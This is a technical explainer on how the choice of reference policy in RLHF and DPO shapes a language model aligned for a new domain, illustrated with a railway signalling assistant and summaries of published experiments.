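# Choosing the reference policy when aligning a language model for a new domain

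## What a reference policy is and which models can serve as one

A reference policy is a fixed language model used as an anchor in alignment training, which rewards the new model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from the anchor. The choice of reference policy matters most when the new model has to work in a field that general training data hardly covers. For example, a railway company might want an assistant for its signalling engineers and have three versions of one model. The base model has learned only to predict text. The public chat version follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The third version is a copy of the base model that the company trained further on its own manuals and fault reports. The engineers have already compared pairs of answers and marked the better one in each, but before preference training can start, the company must decide which version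 the new model should stay close to.

### The objective and the penalty

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives every possible action a probability. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the answer. It usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would choose.

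The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose an engineer reports a frozen signalling computer and only two answers are possible, "restart it" and "call the signaller first". The reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, weighted by the new model's probabilities: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If the reference had given "call the signaller first" a probability of only 0.001, the divergence would be 2.76. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two models in the first case changes the result from 0.51 to 0.37.

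Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where π_ref is the reference, E is an average over prompts and over answers sampled from π itself, and β sets the price of distance. If the call to the signaller earns a reward of 1 and the restart earns 0, the move from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the expected reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.05 and the move pays. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.51 and it does not. Real values tend to be small. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used 0.02. Human ratings there were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

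Because of the order of the two models in the KL term, the penalty is large where the new model puts substantial probability on something the reference makes unlikely, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In practice, instead of summing over all possible answers, the trainer samples an answer from the model in training, computes its log-probability under both models and takes the difference. The reference never changes and only has to return probabilities for text that another model wrote. A model behind an interface that returns only text therefore can't serve as the reference. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that each sampled answer needs a full pass through the reference, which can take a lot of compute at scale.

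### Where the reference sits in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs, each with a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective. Its best possible policy is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, so one can turn the relation round and write the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the loss

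−E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference is in both denominators. DPO has no visible penalty term, and it is easy to think of the reference as a technicality of the implementation, but every probability in the loss is a probability relative to the reference.

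The implied reward can therefore rank two answers correctly even when the model is more likely to give the worse one, as Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) point out in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. Suppose training moves the probabilities of the two answers in the example from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.8. The better answer's probability has doubled and the worse one's has fallen, so the difference inside σ is now positive and the implied reward ranks the pair correctly. The model is still four times as likely to recommend the restart, which is the worse answer.

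### Three jobs that one checkpoint usually does

Much of the confusion about references comes from the fact that the same checkpoint tends to do three separate jobs. It supplies the starting weights. It is the target of the penalty. And it writes the answers that people compare, from which the reward model or the DPO loss learns what is better. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one supervised model did all of this: it sampled the initial summaries for labelers to compare, it initialised the policy, and the KL term penalised distance from it. (Some of the later comparisons also included summaries from the current policy, from human writers and from various baselines.)

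Software defaults reinforce the habit. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source training library, the reference is an optional setting that defaults to the model as it was before training. The quick-start example specifies only a model and a public preference dataset, so the starting model becomes the reference without anyone choosing it, while the answers come from whatever models the dataset's makers sampled.

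Neither the objective nor the loss requires one model to fill all three roles. Liu and colleagues started DPO from one model and used other, more capable models as the reference. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues penalized divergence from the pretrained GPT model to try to recover lost scores on public language benchmarks, but this did not work. Their standard recipe also used two different supervised models. The one they evaluated as a baseline had trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data), while the one that served as both the starting point and the reference for reinforcement learning had trained for two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

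Using different models as the starting checkpoint and the reference changes how training behaves. When the same model fills both roles, every ratio in the DPO loss equals 1 at the first step, and each pair begins with the same loss of ln 2, about 0.69. With two different models, the starting loss varies from pair to pair. If the reference strongly favours the worse answer and the starting checkpoint is indifferent, the checkpoint already scores as a large improvement over the reference, so the pair contributes almost no gradient even though the model has learned nothing from it. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, call this gradient starvation.

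It also matters which model wrote the answers used to train the reward model. The penalty is partly meant to keep the new model's answers similar to those, because the reward model's scores mean little on other kinds of answers. This works if the reference, or a model close to it, wrote the training answers. If the railway's engineers compared answers from the copy trained on manuals, but the team uses the public chat model as the reference, the penalty pulls the new model towards text on which nobody has checked the reward model.

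### How the three candidates are made

All three candidates begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a large, varied body of text. The base model is the network at the end of this stage. It can continue a manual or a forum thread, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions or decline them.

After pretraining, a chat model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers, and then preference training, which adjusts it with reinforcement learning or DPO. Both stages are small compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. A public chat model has usually been through preference training that penalised it for moving away from a reference, its own earlier SFT checkpoint. A team that uses the chat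 model as its reference therefore inherits the effects of the original developer's choice of reference.

A domain-adapted checkpoint can be made in more than one way. The railway continued pretraining the base model on its manuals, and could follow that with SFT on worked examples from the signalling department. It could instead have trained the finished chat model on the same manuals. Both results would be called "the domain model", but they are rather different reference policies. The first learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the team's own examples teach it to, while the second already refuses them, though the further training may weaken that behaviour.

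Many small public models are distilled, meaning that they learned to imitate a larger model. Cha and Cho observe that practitioners often use such a model as the reference because it takes little compute to run and is easy to get. They object that distillation keeps common answers and drops rare ones, and most of the answers in a specialist field are rare outside it.

### Two kinds of new domain

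Here, a new domain is a field whose texts and tasks were scarce or absent in the candidate reference's training data. Whether a domain is new therefore depends on the model. Signalling is new to the public chat version, but much less so to the copy trained on the manuals. The term covers two situations, which require different things from a reference.

In an unfamiliar field, the reference policy spreads its probability over many plausible answers. For example, if the prompt asks what fault code 4417 means on a particular railway interlocking (the system that stops conflicting signals from clearing at once), the right answer gets a tiny probability and no single wrong answer dominates.

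In a contradicting field, the reference has learned something definite that conflicts with the field's rules. For example, general repair advice on the web begins with a restart, but a railway's rulebook might forbid one until the signaller has stopped the traffic. The conflict can also be over behaviour, as in security testing, where a tester with a client's permission needs working attack code but a chat model's training pushes it towards refusal.

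Raising the probability of a right answer from one in a thousand to one in two incurs the same KL penalty whether the reference contradicts the field and puts the remaining probability on a single wrong answer, or is unfamiliar with the field and spreads it over five hundred, so long as the wrong answers shrink in proportion. The two cases differ in how the reference ranks pairs of answers. In an unfamiliar field, it ranks a good and a bad answer more or less at random, and modest preference data can be enough to put the good one first. In a field it contradicts, it consistently ranks the bad answer higher by a wide margin. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the condition under which that margin is too wide. If the reference's log-odds in favour of the worse answer exceed the reward gap divided by β, even the exact optimum of the objective still ranks the worse answer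 higher. In the restart example, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, training with a reward gap of 1 reverses the order at β = 0.1 but cannot at β = 1.

Training on more domain text is the natural remedy when a model is unfamiliar with the domain. It is less clearly the remedy when the domain contradicts what the model has learned, because the pretraining data still contains many examples of the old rule, and some of the contradicted behaviour may be safety behaviour that the team wants to keep everywhere else. Most real projects involve some of both problems.

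### Where the default came from

The penalty predates chat models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recurrent networks that composed melodies and proposed drug-like molecules. Earlier work had used a pretrained network only for its starting weights, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what the network had learned from data. That loss matters when the reward is a set of hand-written rules of music theory, which can't be trusted as a full definition of a good tune. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised divergence from it. They didn't have to choose between reference models, because the only pretrained network, which had learned from melodies, was the starting checkpoint, the general model and the domain model.

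*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2 and used two kinds of reference. For summaries, the reference was the pretrained model itself. For continuing stories in a given style, it was GPT-2 fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a collection of books, which makes it an early domain-adapted reference. The paper gives three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the team relied on the reference to keep it coherent and on topic. The third reason matters most for new domains, because it means the policy depends on the reference for whatever the reward leaves out.

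Stiennon and colleagues then made the SFT model the reference, and InstructGPT extended this from summarizing Reddit posts to following general instructions. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model whenever it is available, because the preference data were sampled from it. When it is not available, they advise first training a substitute on the preferred answers, so that the reference is closer to the unknown model that wrote the data. Descriptions from 2026 still give the SFT model as the usual choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses as what such a reference carries. Lambert adds that an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint is sometimes used instead, and notes in *Lecture 10* that some recent recipes for reasoning models and agents have no reference.

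Using the SFT model as the reference made sense for the projects that set this default. Stiennon and colleagues' SFT model had trained on the same task that the preference stage then improved, and it had written many of the answers being compared. Cha and Cho complain that later work took the choice for granted and studied only how strongly, or by what formula, to hold a model to its reference. In a new domain, the default no longer identifies a single model. For the railway, "the SFT model" could mean the public chat version, which learned to follow instructions and to refuse, or the copy trained on the manuals, which learned the task and wrote the answers the engineers compared.

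## What the trained model takes over from its reference

The railway's choice between the public chat model and the copy trained on its manuals still matters after training, because the best policy under the objective is the reference with its probabilities reweighted according to the reward. When two answers receive the same reward, the trained model keeps their relative probabilities from the reference.

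### The optimum and the odds rule

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over every possible answer y:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The marginal value of probability, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum

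π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

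π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Under the odds rule, if two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the reference, at every β. Lowering β magnifies existing differences in reward but can't create new ones. Tone, level of detail, assumptions about who is asking and demographic biases therefore all carry over in the reference's proportions unless the reward depends on them.

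Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. Without the penalty there is no prior, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even when the reward is perfect and training explores every answer. They also distinguish defining the wrong target from failing to reach the right one in training. Because the reference is part of the target, better optimisation won't fix a bad choice of reference.

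The analogy is imperfect in a way that matters for a new domain, because more data doesn't reduce the prior's influence as it would in ordinary Bayesian inference. More comparisons from the railway's engineers make the reward more accurate, but β alone sets the prior's weight. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Four answers and three references

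Suppose an engineer asks how to clear a fault on an interlocking, and every possible reply is one of four types. Answer A clears the fault after the signaller has stopped the traffic. Answer B clears it just as well, but while trains are still running. Answer C is fluent but wrong, and answer D is a needless refusal. The reward measures only whether the procedure clears the fault, so it is 3 for A and B and 0 for C and D. The table applies the formula to three invented references.

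| Model | A: correct, safe | B: correct, unsafe | C: fluent, wrong | D: refusal | A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reference | .010 | .010 | .970 | .010 | 1:1 |
| after training, β = 1 | .145 | .145 | .702 | .007 | 1:1 |
| after training, β = 0.5 | .446 | .446 | .107 | .001 | 1:1 |
| Chat reference | .009 | .001 | .690 | .300 | 9:1 |
| after training, β = 1 | .152 | .017 | .579 | .252 | 9:1 |
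| after training, β = 0.5 | .723 | .080 | .137 | .060 | 9:1 |
| Domain-adapted reference | .200 | .200 | .590 | .010 | 1:1 |
| after training, β = 1 | .465 | .465 | .068 | .001 | 1:1 |
| after training, β = 0.5 | .498 | .498 | .004 | .000 | 1:1 |

At β = 1, the model anchored to the domain-adapted reference is correct 93% of the time, against 29% for the base reference and 17% for the chat reference. Halving β closes most of this gap, raising the chat-anchored model to 80% and the base-anchored one to 89%. A smaller β can therefore make up for a reference with little domain knowledge, provided that the reward scores correctness. It does not change the ratio of safe to unsafe answers, which stays at 1:1, 9:1 and 1:1. A team that tested only for correctness would pick the domain-anchored model at β = 0.5, which gives the unsafe procedure half the time.

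The chat reference doesn't keep unsafe answers rare either. Their probability rises from 0.1% to 8%, because B has the same reward as A and its probability grows by the same factor. As β approaches zero, it would reach 10%. The trained model keeps the chat reference's share of correct answers that are safe. It also keeps some of the reference's tendency to refuse, and at β = 1 it still refuses to answer the engineer a quarter of the time.

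All of this assumes that the reward model scores A and B equally, which real reward models seldom do. By the odds rule, for training to move the domain-adapted reference's 1:1 odds to the chat model's 9:1, the reward has to score the safe answer higher by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. That is 1.1 at β = 0.5 and only 0.22 at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, small errors in the reward can therefore outweigh a strong preference in the reference. If the reward model scores B higher by 0.22, perhaps because it is shorter and more direct, then at β = 0.1 this cancels the chat reference's whole preference for the safe answer.

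Real training also falls short of the formula. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the KL penalty barely increases when a model drops valid answers that the reference would give. Suppose the domain-anchored model moved all of A's probability to B. Its reward would not change, and its penalty would rise by about β × ln 2, which is 0.07 at β = 0.1, compared with a reward of 3. Noise in training could easily outweigh such a small increase.

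Limits on what the network can represent make such a collapse more likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one, starting from eight random base models. As the penalty weakened, nearly every output came to earn the reward, but the variety of outputs shrank towards zero and the models moved away from the ideal target, even though other bigram models were much closer to it. A transformer is far more flexible than a bigram model, so the effect may be milder in practice. The odds rule describes only the ideal target, so a team has to measure how close the trained model comes to it.

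### Coverage

The three references in the table give correct answers a total probability of 2%, 1% and 40%, respectively. This total is the reference's coverage of correct answers, and for a given reward and β it determines how often the ideal trained model is correct.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that good coverage is necessary for best-of-N sampling, in which a model drafts N answers and a scorer keeps the best. It distinguishes coverage of whole texts from coverage of final answers. If the railway only needs the right diagnosis, any reasoning that reaches it will do. If the steps must come in a safe order, the reference must cover the whole procedure, which is a much stricter requirement. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews related evidence from reasoning models. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets a few attempts, but the base models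 often catch up when given many. This suggests that training mainly raised the probability of solutions the base models could already produce.

Cha and Cho argue that distillation prunes rare behaviour, and that a team that then uses the distilled model as its reference faces two traps. In the sampling trap, the model in training stays close to the reference, so it almost never produces the missing behaviour and the reward has nothing to reinforce. In the learning trap, the behaviour does turn up, but the penalty term −β log(π/π_ref) tends to minus infinity as the reference's probability tends to zero, whatever the reward. They recommend aligning a model with broad coverage (originally "recall", and "distributional coverage" in the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) before distilling it.

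The first test of this used points in a plane, where coverage could be controlled directly. The true distribution had eight clusters. A broad model fitted six of them, and a distilled copy kept only three or four. The task was to steer each model towards one chosen cluster, with a reward of up to 10 for points near its centre. In one illustration, both models had a precision of −2.27, measured as the average log-probability of the model's own samples under the true distribution. The distilled copy had clearly worse recall, the average log-probability of true samples under the model, at −2.96 against −2.01 for the broad model.

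Across 20 runs per setting, aligning the broad model before distilling it gave higher rewards and more samples in the target cluster than distilling first. The result held for DPO and for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO (proximal policy optimization). Longer training didn't make up for using the distilled reference. At β of 1 or more, the model trained from that reference sometimes ended with higher overall recall than the model aligned first, but only because it spread its probability indiscriminately, and it still missed the target.

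The language-model test used SmolLM2, a family of small open models, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model serving as the ground truth. Cha and Cho sampled ten million texts from it, all beginning with "The", and trained a 360-million-parameter model on them as the broad reference. They then distilled that model into a 135-million-parameter narrow reference, sampling at a temperature of 0.95 (temperatures below 1 favour likely text). The reward came from another 135-million-parameter model, distilled from the broad reference at a temperature of 0.8. With PPO at β = 0.7, averaged over three runs, aligning before distilling gave higher reward, precision on the target and overall recall than distilling before aligning. With DPO, aligning first again gave higher reward and precision, but distilling first gave slightly higher recall.

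This is decent evidence that aligning a small distilled model works badly, but less clear evidence about the effect of the reference. The broad reference was also a larger network, and both pipelines used the reference as the starting checkpoint, so the comparison changed the reference, the model size and the starting point all at once. The target also came from a model distilled from the broad reference, so it consisted of text to which the broad reference already assigned high probability. Nothing in the set-up resembles a new domain. Cha and Cho note that the models were small, the prompt trivial and the preferences free of noise.

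### What a rare answer costs, and how often it turns up

The learning trap is also less absolute in practice than in the limit. A language model hardly ever gives a text a probability of exactly zero, as Cha and Cho acknowledge, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the text is. If the reference gives an answer a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty for moving nearly all the probability to that answer is about β × ln(1,000,000), or β × 13.8. This is 0.28 at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and 1.4 at β = 0.1. Any particular page of text is extremely unlikely, but the model doesn't have to settle on one wording, so the relevant probability is that of all acceptable wordings together.

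Whether the penalty blocks a rare behaviour depends on the scale of the reward. In the SmolLM2 experiment, at β = 0.7, the penalty for a one-in-a-million behaviour would be 9.7, and the scoring rule capped the reward at about 8.5, so the penalty could block it. The penalty would be even larger for a missing cluster in the plane. If the surviving clusters kept their original width, the centre of a missing one would be about six billion times less likely than the centre of its nearest neighbour. At β = 1, the penalty for moving there would be more than 22, for a reward of at most 10.

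The penalty for departing from the reference also starts at zero. When training begins at the reference, both models give every answer the same probability, so the first rare success earns its full reward. The penalty grows only as the trained model makes that answer more likely. It therefore limits how far the model ends up from the reference but does little to stop it from starting to move away.

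With too few samples, training may never find a successful answer to reinforce. If the reference policy succeeds once in a million answers, a run that drew one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts would have a 3% chance of containing a success.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of starting probability directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce a film quotation, rewarding only the complete text. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, had not produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and it stayed at zero. When Clay and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture containing the quotation before reinforcement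 learning, all four learned it, and even Qwen2-1.5B rose from 8% to 92.5%.

A more informative reward can make up for the shortage. In an experiment by Clay and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward for the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving partial credit for each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Qwen2-7B had started at about the same rate on the quotation, yet here training on the final answer alone stalled, so no single threshold of coverage seems to hold across tasks. Partial credit failed for a version of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the right answer. It earned more and more credit for the steps but never solved the problem.

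This is one problem, and the reward for its steps relied on people who already knew the solution. A railway might be able to do the same for fault-finding by giving credit for identifying the right subsystem and for calling the signaller first, but it would have to write down the steps for each kind of fault.

At the beginning of training, the supply of good answers depends on the starting checkpoint, not the reference, although these experiments don't separate the two. A team could start from its domain-adapted copy and anchor to the chat model. It would then see correct answers from the first step, and the penalty from the chat model's 1% coverage of them would be at most β × 4.6. But the optimum would still be the one in the table for the chat reference, including its refusals, because the starting checkpoint doesn't appear in the formula.

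### Why DPO rarely reverses the reference's ranking

With DPO, the railway's engineers can write the better answer themselves, so it doesn't matter that the model would hardly ever sample it. But it's hard to get the model to rank that answer above one the reference strongly favours.

In theory this should often be possible. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, restate the odds rule in terms of votes. If a share α of raters prefers y_w to y_l, and the usual model of how rewards produce preferences holds, perfect training gives

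π*(y_w) / π*(y_l) = [ π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ] · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference makes the worse answer 50 times as likely as the better one, and three raters in four prefer the better one. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, so the better answer becomes about 1,200 times as likely. At β = 1, it multiplies those odds by only 3, and the worse answer remains about 17 times as likely.

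Trained models rank answers much less accurately than the formula allows. On a standard validation set, four public chat models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40 to 42% of pairs, while the typical ideal figure for their references was between 93 and 99%. Part of the gap comes from length, since people tend to prefer longer answers and a longer text has a lower total probability. Correcting for length raises the models' accuracy to 53 or 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

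Chen and colleagues then tracked the rankings during DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. The loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, after which the model begins to overfit, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

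The gradient explains much of this. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), where r̂ is the implied reward, β log(π/π_ref). If DPO starts at the reference, both implied rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The gradient is therefore substantial at first, even for a pair where the reference strongly prefers the worse answer. (The gradient starvation that Cha and Cho describe assumes a model that is already indifferent between the two answers.) The weight falls as training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Because the loss measures improvement over the reference, the pair soon counts as learned.

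How far the weight falls before the ranking flips depends on β and on the size of the reference's mistake. With a ratio of 50, the weight at the flip is 0.40 if β = 0.1, which is still most of its starting value, but only 0.02 if β = 1. The pair's loss starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.52 in the first case and to 0.02 in the second. Training usually stops long before a pair's loss reaches 0.02.

Long answers make this worse because the differences at each token compound. If the reference favours each token of a 200-token answer by only 10% on average, its ratio for the whole answer is about 190 million, and even at β = 0.1 the weight at the flip is only 0.13. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to learn were much longer than the easy ones. They also found that fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers before DPO hardly improved its rankings, since this training doesn't show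 the model which answers are worse. A copy trained on the railway's correct procedures therefore won't necessarily rank them above the shortcuts familiar from web text.

However, reversing more pairs doesn't always improve the model. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own answers to a baseline's. Both rose early in training, but as the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. If the railway trains until every pair is in the right order, it may get a model that ranks the engineers' examples correctly but writes worse answers.

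## Experiments that change the reference, and tests to run before training

In most DPO experiments the reference is a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, so the results can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. A few researchers have changed only the reference, keeping the starting checkpoint and the preference data fixed. They all used general chat data, so their results are better evidence of how much the reference can matter than of which one the railway should choose.

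### Same start, different references

Liu and colleagues ran the cleanest of these experiments, with two starting checkpoints of about 7 billion parameters. One was the SFT model from Zephyr, an open recipe for turning Mistral 7B into a chat model, and the other was Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 answer pairs scored by GPT-4. For the reference, they used the starting checkpoint itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, or the ten times larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and they ran each combination at several values of β.

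The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 804 general instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. They are corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

| Starting checkpoint (score before DPO) | Reference (its own score) | Best score after DPO | β of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B SFT (7.57) | itself | 16.25 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B SFT | Mistral-Instruct (20.55) | 20.25 | 1 |
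| Mistral-7B SFT | Llama-3-70B (34.40) | 15.37 | 0.01 |
| Tulu-2-7B (8.50) | itself | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Mistral-Instruct (20.55) | 7.85 | 1 |
| Tulu-2-7B | Llama-3-70B (34.40) | 11.17 | 1 |

Replacing the reference with Mistral-Instruct raised the Mistral checkpoint's score by four points. Training Tulu with the same reference made it worse, and its output degenerated completely at β = 0.1 and below.

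When a stronger reference helped, the best β also changed by a factor of 50 to 100. β has to be small when the reference is the starting checkpoint, because every improvement is a departure from it, whereas moving closer to a better model is already an improvement. If a model's margin on a pair is the logarithm of its odds for the better answer over the worse one, the gradient weight described earlier equals σ(β × (reference's margin − trained model's margin)). At a large β, this weight is close to 1 until the trained model's margin catches up with the reference's, and close to 0 afterward, so training mostly copies the reference's margins and then stops. The Mistral scores fit this account. At β = 10 the model already reached 18.74, and its best score was just below the reference's own.

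If the railway trained its domain copy against the public chat model at a large β, the copy would therefore adopt the chat model's ranking of the engineers' pairs. Training would do little to correct the pairs that the chat model ranks wrongly. In a contradicting field, those are the pairs the engineers care about most.

### Compatibility

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model in training. The Mistral checkpoint and Mistral-Instruct come from the same base model, and Tulu 2 and Llama 3 belong to the same family. Llama 2 and Llama 3 cut text into tokens differently, but DPO needs only the probability of each whole answer, so this didn't prevent training. (Reinforcement learning usually applies the penalty token by token and would need a shared vocabulary.)

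The evidence for the Llama half of this explanation is weak. Compared with self-reference, the Llama-3 reference changed the two scores by −0.88 and +0.71. Both changes are smaller than the standard error, which is roughly one point for a win rate between 10 and 16% on 804 prompts. Liu and colleagues report no error bars, and they picked the best β on the same benchmark. With Llama 3 as its reference, the Mistral checkpoint scored 9.59 at β = 1, 15.37 at 0.01 and 11.70 at 0.005, which looks more like instability than a trend.

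The difference between the two Mistral-Instruct results is much larger than the noise, and it shows that a reference's quality alone doesn't determine whether it will help. The experiment covered only four pairings with an outside reference, so it can't show that shared ancestry explains the difference. Liu and colleagues would like a way to measure similarity in advance, but they note that estimates of the KL divergence between two models vary too much to be easily used for this. They also leave open whether any of these findings hold for models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

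The finding is mildly reassuring for the railway, since its three candidates all come from one base model. But it is a reason to be cautious about using a bigger chat model from another developer as the reference.

### References that have already learned the preferences

In a preliminary experiment in *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of a reference model's size and its prior alignment. They trained two Mistral-based chat models on UltraFeedback and averaged their scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which test whether a model gives the correct answer the highest probability. The first model rose from 65.84 to 68.87 with itself as the reference, to 67.86 with the 70-billion-parameter SOLAR-0-70B, and to 70.13 with a 7-billion-parameter model that Intel had already trained with DPO. The second rose from 66.10 to 68.41 with itself as the reference, to 68.90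 with SOLAR-0-70B, and to 69.72 with Intel's model.

Kim and colleagues conclude that prior alignment matters more than size. They argue that the reference's margin acts as a lower bound, because the loss pushes the trained model's margin above it, and that an aligned reference sets a higher bound. But Intel's model, like the trained model, started from Mistral 7B, while SOLAR-0-70B descends from Llama 2, so compatibility with the trained model would also explain the results.

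Outside models also bring risks. Kim and colleagues point out that a team that uses one as the reference gives up control over it, and that it may have safety or fairness problems specific to the team's domain. Their method, stepwise DPO, avoids this by splitting the preference data into chunks and using the model trained on one chunk as both the starting point and the reference for the next. On a model with 10.7 billion parameters, it scored 74.31, against 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and the gain depended on putting the easier dataset first. With a random split, the score was 72.56, so a more aligned reference wasn't enough by itself.

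Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, also made the reference from the starting checkpoint, but their method better isolates the reference's effect. They first trained the checkpoint on the preference data as usual. Then they trained the original checkpoint again on the same data, using the model from the first run as the reference. As a result, the pairs have different weights from the first step, instead of all starting at 0.5, and pairs that the model learned well in the first run count for more than pairs it failed to learn.

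Across four Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points on average. Because the second run doubles the training, Pan and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO for two passes through the data on two of the models. It scored 11.0 and 35.2, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for the new method. As in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the best β was usually larger with the new reference, for example 0.2 instead of 0.005 on the Qwen2.5-7B base model. Liu and colleagues had tried nearly the same thing with their Mistral checkpoint and gained only half a point, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) recommends a same-size reference of this kind as an alternative that needs less compute than a larger model, although in that paper the reference also selects which tokens to train on.

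These papers disagree about whether the reference should have seen the preference data. On UltraFeedback, the average margin of Kim and colleagues' SFT model was −38.6. It was −25.1 after DPO on a different dataset and 84.4 after DPO on UltraFeedback. They think the last figure probably reflects overfitting, and warn that this could easily happen by accident because developers of open models often don't make clear what data they used. Pan and colleagues deliberately reused the preference data. They split UltraFeedback in half and found that a reference trained on the same half as the final model gave scores of 13.9 and 14.1, against 12.9 and 13.8 for a reference trained on the other half. The differences are small, but the overlap did no visible harm. Kim and colleagues measured the inflated margin but didn't train a model against that reference, so their warning is plausible but unproven.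 A railway with only a few thousand comparisons would overfit sooner, and could check for this by computing the margin on held-out pairs.

### Training without a reference

If a bad reference can do this much damage, a team might prefer to use none. Liu and colleagues tested this with a control that removes only the reference from the DPO loss. They prove that the resulting objective rewards entropy, or spread-out probability, instead of penalising distance from the reference. Its optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), the same as the earlier formula gives when the reference assigns equal probability to every possible text. A trained model would then inherit nothing from a reference, but it still starts from the checkpoint's weights, and short training doesn't move it far from them.

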